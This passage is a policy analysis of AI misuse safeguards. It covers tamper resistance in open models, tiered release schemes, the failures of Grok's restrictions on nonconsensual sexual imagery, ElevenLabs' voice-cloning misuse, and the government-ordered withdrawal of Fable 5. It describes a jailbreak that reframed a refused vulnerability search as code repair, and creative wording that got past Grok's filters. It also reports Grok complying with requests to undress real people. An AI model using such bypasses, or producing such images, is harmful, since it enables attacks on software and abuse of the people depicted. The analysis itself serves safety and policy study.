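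Tampering attack resistance (TAR) trains a model against simulated attempts to undo its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues considered it promising in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it because it was expensive and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent and less capable at unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues add that researchers' tests can make such defences look more durable than they are. They also describe other ideas, including encrypting a model so that only authorised users can modify it, but nobody has yet shown that this works on the largest models.

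Tamper resistance may work better when combined with filtering. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if someone supplies a document that contains them. Models with circuit breaking were much worse at using such documents, even when the answer was in the text. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together gave better protection across a range of attacks than either alone. None of their models withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

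### Can someone put back what was left out?

The main objection to all this work is that it only delays a determined person. O'Brien and colleagues largely concede this, noting that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone equipped to do the first hundred could continue at little extra cost.

The researchers reply that the training material is the bottleneck. WMDP-Bio and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they contain harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted to teach a model real weapons knowledge would need experts to assemble the material, and a person with such experts has less need of the model. This argument is reasonable for biology, although the researchers admit that nobody knows how the effort of collecting such material relates to the harm it would do. It seems weaker for hacking, where people openly publish puzzles and their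 solutions.

They argue similarly that if a misuser can find an outside document himself, the model adds little by reading it to him. This argument may be incomplete, because a model can also adapt the document to the equipment at hand and give the step-by-step help that worries Nageswaran. Wallace and colleagues report that web browsing substantially improves models' results on biology tests.

The objection is strongest when misusers share their work. The difficulty of restoring a capability deters people only if each of them has to do it themselves. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. After that, the precaution's protection depends on how well hosting sites find and remove the altered copies. Filtering still helps because it makes the first copy harder to produce, so fewer people can make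 one.

### The cost to legitimate users

Precautions of this kind make a model less useful to everyone. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical exams, and their answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct. They also did slightly worse at biology, because no filter separates neighbouring subjects perfectly. A developer who removed virology from the training data for safety would presumably also make the model less useful to people working on vaccines.

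Reducing a model's knowledge of hacking also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that knew less about hacking might have been less useful to Hugging Face's investigators after the break-in there.

A host can avoid some of this loss. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. The model's ability to use documents it is given, which weakens filtering in an open model, would then be useful. Developers could also confine a dangerous capability to a separate part of the model during training and withhold that part at release, though Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

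### Proposals for tiered open release

If precautions only reduce the risk, someone has to decide which models are safe enough to publish with them. Several groups have proposed sorting models into tiers that require different evidence. Özcan and colleagues argued for an early version in 2025, and two more detailed schemes followed in 2026.

| Proposal | Weights open to anyone | Evidence before publication | Who judges it |
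|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Models with demonstrated safety | A structured case: precise safety claims, evidence and the argument linking them | Developers, using standards from AI safety institutes and other experts |
| Toh and Jain | Models for learning, and some for research | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and proof that safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning | An independent evaluation body |
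| Tse and colleagues | Models whose risk stays broadly acceptable even after modification | Simulated tampering, audits with full access to the weights, and comparison with existing tools | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models |

Toh and Jain would rate a model on its capability, its ability to act without supervision, its intended field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide its tier, so a company could not get a powerful model into the open tier by calling it educational. Nobody could download models in the top tier, however well their developers had filtered them.

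A framework by Tse and colleagues, written by Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.AI, leaves more room for judgement. It divides models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release green models openly straight away. For a yellow model, the developer would start with a narrower option, such as access for vetted researchers, while it considers whether to publish the weights. Red models stay unpublished unless a new evaluation changes the result. The boundaries depend on both the model and how well society can absorb the harm, so a model could move from yellow to green as defences improve. They should also be stricter than for a hosted model of equal ability.

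Both schemes call for evidence that is hard to produce with current science. A developer can report that its safeguards survived every attack it tried, but it can't test attacks that people will invent after publication. Toh and Jain would place a model provisionally in the next tier up until its developer provides the evidence. Tse and colleagues ask developers to report wider uncertainty for open models than for hosted ones, and to check periodically whether releases that were each acceptable have together created an unacceptable risk. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's skills, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register a trial plan in advance. That would make it harder for a company to choose a weak hypothetical attacker after seeing the results, though the tests still wouldn't be conclusive.

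## Does restricting a hosted tool after misuse stop the misuse?

A company that hosts an AI tool can correct its safeguards while people are misusing it, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to get them right before release. Elon Musk's companies did this twice in January 2026 with Grok, his AI company xAI's chatbot, after users of X, the social network xAI owned, had been asking it to undress real people in photographs. Journalists and researchers counted the images at the height of the misuse and tested Grok again after the restrictions, so this case is the best evidence so far on what a restriction achieves. The restrictions ended most of the misuse in public posts on X, but Grok's own app and website went on producing similar images, and other services would make them for free.

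### How the images spread

On December 24, 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images and videos, including those posted by other people. The owner of a photograph did not have to agree and might never know. Users sent requests to Grok's public account, which posted the altered pictures where anyone on X could see them. By the last days of December, large numbers of users were asking Grok to put women and girls in tiny bikinis and then pushing for more, according to the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

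On December 31 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's first public comment on the misuse, on January 2, was a laughing emoji. The next day he wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

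Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years, but their users had to find the app, often pay for it, and post the result somewhere. Grok let users make and post the picture in one step, on a network where the victim and her acquaintances could see it. This made the misuse much worse, but it also let X stop both the making and the publishing of such pictures by changing Grok's account.

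### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how many sexualised images Grok's account had posted. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed a full day of its output from January 5 to 6. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, or 85% of everything the account generated, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify the picture as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images and found that 12,995 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

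| Count | Period | What it covers | Estimated total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, January 5–6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million | About 8,300 |
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of men, women and children | About 3 million of 4.6 million | About 11,400 |

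The estimates agree to within a factor of two, and most of the difference probably comes from the definitions. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million includes many pictures that would be unremarkable if the person had chosen to pose that way. Its figure for children is less certain. It found 101 such images in the sample and scaled this up to more than 23,000, so chance alone could make the true number about a fifth higher or lower. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X and lost in the first court, which might be a reason to doubt its count. But the newspaper's separate count, with a narrower definition, makes the result hard to dismiss.

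Oh also counted new undressing images on five other leading websites, which averaged 79 an hour. News reports of her work, including The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), do not make clear whether that is the average for each site or for all five together, so Grok's account was producing somewhere between 17 and 85 times as many as the five sites combined. The comparison covers only published images, and many people who use nudifying sites keep the pictures or send them privately.

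### The paywall

X limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. But subscribers could still ask Grok to undress a stranger, and it would post the result.

The paywall also covered only X, the most public way to misuse Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on the day of the change that Grok's separate app still let people make pictures without subscribing. Wired found that Grok's website was still producing extremely graphic images of real people, including apparent children, for free.

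Afisha Daily's *Илон Маск запретил Grok создавать откровенные изображения реальных людей* reported that the company made the change so that violations would be easier to track and stop. A subscriber has a payment card on file, so in theory the company or the police can identify them. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that he was unconvinced, because people can easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also pointed out that this kind of safeguard helps only after someone has made the image. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was a target of many of the images, and she said that many of the accounts targeting her already belonged to verified subscribers.

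St. Clair's experience suggests that a paywall turns away people who were joining in because it was free and everyone else was doing it, and there seem to have been a great many of them. Someone with a grudge against a particular woman will often pay $8, the monthly fee for St. Clair's subscription.

Being able to trace users helps only if the company acts on the information. In September 2026, X reported that it had acted against 780,000 accounts in the previous month and that its reports had led to 543 arrests that year, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk’s promises*. Those figures cover child abuse material across the whole network, so it is unclear from them whether card details ever helped to catch anyone who had misused Grok.

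### The block on editing real people

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The restriction applied worldwide, including to subscribers, Bloomberg's Wagner reported in *XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash*. In countries where such images are illegal, the company would also block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing.

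On the public account, the block mostly worked. Conger and colleagues found a week later that Grok was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis, though it would still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In early February, Reuters reporters found that the account was no longer producing images in the same volume.

Harrison Dupré reported that on January 15, reporters at Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge found that Grok's app and website still made photorealistic nude images of real people, including for users in Britain. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also described the app as still undressing people in images after the block. Desmarais (2026) reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it examined. That is weaker evidence of misuse, because the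 analysis would also count pornography of imaginary adults.

Reuters did the most careful test. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told it that the subjects had not consented. Reuters first published the results in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives a fuller account.

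Between January 14 and 16, Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those cases the reporters had warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade that person. Between January 27 and 28, after Reuters had sent the company questions, Grok produced images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%). With so few prompts, the drop could easily be due to chance. Across both periods, Grok answered that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases.

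The reporters also ran the same or nearly the same prompts through OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused every one. So in early 2026 other companies already had safeguards that stopped these requests. Grok's failures in the app and website are therefore weak evidence of what a determined host can do, and better evidence of how far xAI had chosen to go. Reuters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so its results don't show whether Grok would have refused those.

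Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reported in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published in October 2026, that the company had restricted the standalone service in January so that people could not use it to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothing. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results from late January, when some of the reporters were in Britain. The company may have made the change in the last days of the month, or the new safeguards may have been easy to get past.

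### What testers found later in 2026

The restrictions continued to have gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that the safeguards blocked the more obvious requests but creative wording still got through. In April, after NBC News reported further abuse, X's safety team repeated that X prohibited users from using its tools to undress real people.

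In June Wired went through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a member of the US Congress, some of them photorealistic. The company did not reply to questions but soon removed the material, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Ajder said then that X and xAI had made some changes but still fell short of other mainstream tools. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) noted that guides to getting past the safeguards were circulating openly. Around the end of August, the news agency AFP tried again and could still turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, Protothema's *Συγκλονίζει γυναίκα* reported.

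These tests show that misuse was still possible, but nobody outside the company can tell how common it was, because Grok's website hides the dates of images and keeps them private unless the user shares them. The public account produced only a small part of Grok's output. Grok generated 10 billion images a month in the first three months of 2026, according to filings by SpaceX (which absorbed xAI in February) cited in The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now*. At the height of the January misuse, the public account was posting about 15 million images a month, less than 0.2% of that. Most of the other images were presumably harmless, or at least showed nobody real. But if even a tiny share were fakes of real people, there could be more of them in private than were ever posted on X.

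The restrictions also did nothing about pictures that were already on X. Many victims told reporters in January that their complaints had gone unanswered and the images were still up. Unusually, the same company ran both the model and the site where the pictures were posted, so it could have deleted every post Grok's account had made, though not the copies people had saved or posted elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases from before the restrictions in which Grok had made sexualised or exploitative images of children, some of whom the authorities already knew as victims of abuse.

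### Country blocks

Indonesia and Malaysia cut off access to Grok around January 11, and the Philippines later did the same. Some reports, including Harrison Dupré's timeline, describe the block as covering all of X. Indonesia had lifted its block by the time Engadget reported that Grok was still undressing men in images.

A national block stops most people in that country from using the tool, at least over an ordinary connection. It does much less to protect people there from having their pictures altered, because a user in another country can still download a photograph of a woman in Jakarta and have Grok alter it. The blocks therefore probably mattered more as pressure on the company than as protection. X announced its worldwide restriction three days after the blocks. But Britain, France, India and the European Union were also pressing the company, and California's attorney general opened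 an investigation on the day of the announcement, so we can't tell which had the most effect. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that xAI knew about the misuse but acted only after regulators pressed it.

### What regulators had decided by the end of 2026

Formal decisions came much more slowly than the restrictions. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January. By October it had finished gathering evidence but had not reached even a provisional view on whether X had broken the law. It could not investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part. Ofcom's talks with the company still led it to block people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tool.

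The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services and reduce them. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X had failed to assess its risks as required. X had published three annual risk reports, and none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users.

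A court in Amsterdam acted sooner, issuing an order over Grok on March 26 with a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to Clubic. Canada's privacy investigation had reached preliminary findings by June. Victims, including three teenagers from Tennessee, had also sued in the United States.

On December 2 the EU began to apply a broader ban on selling or using AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. The ban covers every such service, so it also applies to the other tools a user might try after one is restricted.

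### ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech, tried a paywall three years before X did. In January 2023, days after the company opened its voice-cloning tool to the public, 4chan users made the tool read abusive text in celebrities' voices. In one clip, an imitation of the actress Emma Watson read from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. The company said free, anonymous accounts had made almost all of the malicious clips, and it limited voice cloning to paying customers. It also said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and it released a tool for checking whether a recording came from its system.

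ElevenLabs had a better case for a paywall than X did. It had found that the people misusing its tool were mostly those a paywall would exclude, whereas St. Clair's harassers often already had subscriptions. But the cheapest ElevenLabs plan cost only about $5 a month, so a determined person could still clone a voice.

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary. The magician Paul Carpenter told NBC News that he had made the recording with ElevenLabs for a political consultant, in less than 20 minutes and for about a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account that made it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant, Steve Kramer, $6 million, but a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Having to pay did not prevent the misuse, and identifying who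 was responsible depended partly on outside audio analysts and on Carpenter's willingness to talk.

ElevenLabs then added narrower safeguards, including a list of politicians whose voices users could not clone. Checking consent for everyone else has proved harder. In 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies and found that four, including ElevenLabs, asked users only to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. ElevenLabs and X each charged for the feature first, which discouraged casual misuse, and then had to block particular kinds of request because paying users were misusing it too.

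### Where people could go instead

Displacement means that users turned away by one tool move to a substitute. When X restricted Grok's public account, the nearest substitute was Grok's own app and website, which for at least two weeks would still make much the same pictures from the same photographs. Nobody has published a count of how many people switched.

Dedicated nudifying sites were also easy to find. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that social networks sent more than 5.7 million visits to such sites between December 2025 and March 2026, including about 1.8 million from YouTube and more than 1.3 million from X, according to The Indian Express' *YouTube, X funnel millions of visits to AI deepfake ‘nudify’ apps*. X was therefore sending people to other tools that did the same thing in the same months that it was restricting its own. Most of the sites charged as little as $1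 an image. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, valued the whole business at up to $36 million a year.

Traffic to these sites seems to have grown. ISD counted nearly 21 million visits to them in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *No One is Safe in the Age of Grok*. In October 2026 the ten most popular alone drew more than 38 million, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), though the two counts did not cover the same sites. Some of the new visitors may be former Grok users, but the business was growing before Grok's image editor existed, and millions of people had learned from weeks of news coverage that such pictures were easy to make. The ISD figure for the winter covers four months in a single total, so it can't show whether visits jumped after January 14.

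These figures do show how easily anyone who wanted to could move to another site. When the EU's ban took effect on December 2, researchers from the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the news site Indicator tested the ten most popular sites with a realistic AI-generated photograph of a person. None refused it. Eight began to undress the picture without payment, and five delivered a nude image for free, according to *9 von 10 der größten Nudify-Plattformen trotz EU-Verbot weiter online* (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, Die Grünen. Most asked about consent only with a tick box. Nine of the ten were still online, as Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, had gone offline.

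That result came from the first day of the ban, so it is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in a year. But *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the harm happens on small sites, often based outside the EU, while EU law puts its strongest duties on the largest platforms. The paper favors putting pressure on the companies that the small sites depend on. All ten sites in the December test used the internet services company Cloudflare, eight let visitors log in with a Google account, and at least five took payment through firms such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal.

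Still, some people who misused Grok probably did not move elsewhere. A nudifying site makes pictures without providing an audience, and much of the misuse on X looks like people performing for each other. The number of images rose about fourteenfold after Musk's post and fell sharply once the feature cost money, as one would expect if most users were acting on a whim. Repeating Oh's count after January 14 would be a good test, because if even a tenth of the images had moved to the five other sites she tracked, the number posted there would have at least doubled.

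Other large chatbots refused Reuters' requests, though IBTimes UK found that ChatGPT and Gemini would produce figures in bikinis but blocked anything more graphic. These refusals are probably the main reason that restricting one popular hosted tool can still reduce misuse. The tools that most people already have on their phones mostly won't make the more graphic images, so a casual user has to look for one that will.

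### Does a paywall profit from abuse?

When X put Grok's image editor behind payment, the British prime minister's spokesperson complained that X had merely turned a tool that could produce illegal pictures into a "premium service", Nolan reported. St. Clair called the change a "money grab". Both were arguing that a company that charges for a harmful feature has a reason to keep it.

Some evidence suggests that the company benefited from the attention. On January 6 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that the network had just had the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images. Two former xAI employees estimated that well over half of Grok's traffic goes to adult content, which the company's main rivals largely avoid. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. None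 of this shows how much X earned from subscriptions bought to undress someone in an image, and the sum may have been small. The cost may be much larger, since SpaceX has estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

The company answered that payment makes abusers easier to trace, and that it has "zero tolerance" for sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk blamed the users. Reporters who asked for comment often got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". The tracing argument has some merit, as the ElevenLabs case shows, but payment would have made users just as traceable if Grok had refused to undress people for subscribers too. The critics were right about the five or so days between the paywall and the block, when X was charging for a feature it knew people were using to abuse others. Their argument is weaker after January 14, when subscribing no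 longer gave people that ability on X.

X could have turned off photo editing for everyone and brought it back when the safeguards worked. Harrison Dupré writes that a normal company would have done something similar. The anonymous maker of DeepNude shut down his app within four days of releasing it. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At that rate, if X had turned the feature off on January 3, when Musk first warned users of consequences, Grok's account would have posted about a million fewer such images before X introduced the paywall.

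## What does it take to withdraw a hosted model, and who can order it?

Turning off Grok's photo editor would have removed one feature from one service. Withdrawing a whole model also disrupts the products that depend on it, so a developer needs to prepare well in advance. *Deployment Corrections*, by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what this involves. It mostly considers a developer that discovers a danger and decides for itself what to do. But when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, another company had found the problem and the US government made the decision.

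### What a developer needs in place

A developer first has to notice that something is wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that developers keep testing a model for dangerous abilities after release, because users find ways to extend what it can do. They also recommend checking requests and answers automatically, and collecting reports from outside researchers, users and the news. Staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore them, and shutting the model down at every false alarm would itself do a lot of damage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as blocking a single answer, and a high one for a shutdown.

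The developer should choose those triggers in advance. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to customers whose work is critical to safety. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation of the model until the developer fixes the problem.

Some triggers should work without a human decision, because people can be too slow. The authors cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. They also want the plan to name who may order a shutdown. In one of their examples, a model begins to misbehave at one in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep, and the leader of the night team shuts it down without asking anyone. Toyota gave its factory workers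 a similar power by letting anyone on the production line pull a cord to stop it.

Customers need a fallback for when the model is withdrawn, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. An older model won't always do, since a customer's instructions may be too long for it to process. Many contracts also promise that a service will be available for some minimum share of the time, which could push a developer to bring back a dangerous model early. O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose writing an emergency exception into the contract and settling any refunds beforehand. They also propose that the developer warn safety-critical customers first.

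Even a well-prepared company may hesitate to withdraw a model, because it would lose money and reputation and a less cautious rival might benefit. One proposal is for developers to pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs. A company loses least by withdrawing a model soon after release, before many customers depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days. A developer can withdraw a model this way only while it controls access.

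### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of approved organisations for defensive security work. In April, Anthropic had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the June release several times and that the government did not object.

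On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about a report by its own researchers, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards were supposed to block. The model refused to look for security problems in a piece of code, but complied when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same answers to learn where a program is weak. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

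Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ on how much warning Anthropic had, but in all of them it did not withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow.

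The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred every foreign national from using either model. It was an export control, a rule on what may leave the country. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered immigrants at American companies and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

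Blocking users by country is much easier than blocking them by nationality, since an internet address gives a fair idea of where someone is. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023, and governments blocked Grok inside their own borders in January 2026. Checking nationality requires identity documents, which companies rarely ask chatbot users to provide.

A bypass, rather than any known harm, triggered the withdrawal of Fable 5. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that nobody had shown it a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Nolan notes that the basis for this was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Unless better evidence appears, the withdrawal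 is best understood as a precaution. By contrast, X acted over Grok only after users had made millions of sexualised images.

Business customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8 from the first evening, but switching took some work. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that could send requests to either model. Some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company might have been relying on Fable 5 without choosing it. The firm also warned that moving work to another model could require a new review of data rules and promises to customers. The disruption would probably have been much worse if Fable 5 had been in service for a year instead of three days.

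### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. The first concession came on June 26, two weeks after the order. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees. His letter also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

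The version with fewer safeguards returned first, which suggests the government trusted a list of known users more than safeguards meant to stop unknown ones. *Deployment Corrections* recommends keeping such a list so that a developer can cut off everyone else while customers who badly need the model keep access. Anthropic already had approved partners for Mythos 5 on June 12, but the order made no exception for them or their foreign staff.

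The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

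Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the Fable 5 user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. This affects only the blocked request, so it is far less disruptive than losing the model.

That figure covers one technique, so it shows little about how the classifier would handle a different one. A 99% block rate also wouldn't stop someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, a person who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is less worrying than it sounds, because monitoring can detect a pattern like a hundred near-identical attempts. Anthropic also says that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough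 to help an attacker. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly for such monitoring, although the policy has lost it some goodwill.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, had written that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders but wrong about the fix, at least for the exact technique in the report.

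### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 depends on how it sets its classifiers. They are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security holes, which both attackers and defenders might make. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic also has them block requests that look slightly suspicious but are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

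The classifier also blocks a margin of harmless requests, so a user who gets past it may reach only those. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would annoy users. On the day the model came out, security professionals joked about how much it refused.

On this basis, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three categories. Minor ones reach only the margin or sometimes the ambiguous requests, narrow harmful ones unlock a particular dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put Amazon's bypass in the minor category. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30, but it expects someone eventually will.

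The more harmless requests a company blocks as a safety margin, the more ways there are to get past its safeguards without reaching anything dangerous, and each of them can look alarming in a report. An official who hears only that researchers "bypassed the safeguards" can't tell whether they reached harmless material in the margin or something much worse. The company can tell, but it stands to lose money if the bypass was serious.

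### Scoring a jailbreak

In June 2026, the AI industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. *Deployment Corrections* had urged developers to set thresholds before an incident, but on June 12 Anthropic and the government had no common threshold to apply. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its June 30 proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The right-hand column roughly scores Amazon's bypass, based on the published accounts.

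| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes the user well beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do | Low: weaker public models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Low: it unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works at once and takes little skill to turn into an attack | Medium: the request was simple, but the researchers turned the answers into test scripts by hand |
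| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | High: the press described it within three days |

The result depends on how the scores combine, and the June proposal did not include a rule for that. Averaging them would rate this bypass as moderately serious. But a technique that gives an attacker nothing new is not very dangerous however easy it is to find, so capability gain should probably count for more than the other scores.

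The criteria also measure only what a jailbreak has already unlocked, not what it suggests about the remaining safeguards, which seems to have been the government's main worry. Capability gain depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe as other companies release stronger models, even if attackers can do more harm than before.

Anthropic promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and it invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks they find.

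### Was the order justified?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers no new abilities. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's June 12 statement had not mentioned this code, only the discovery of a few minor flaws that were already known. Still, if its tests are right, attackers could do the same things with other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn, and Kimi K2.7 can't be withdrawn because its weights are public.

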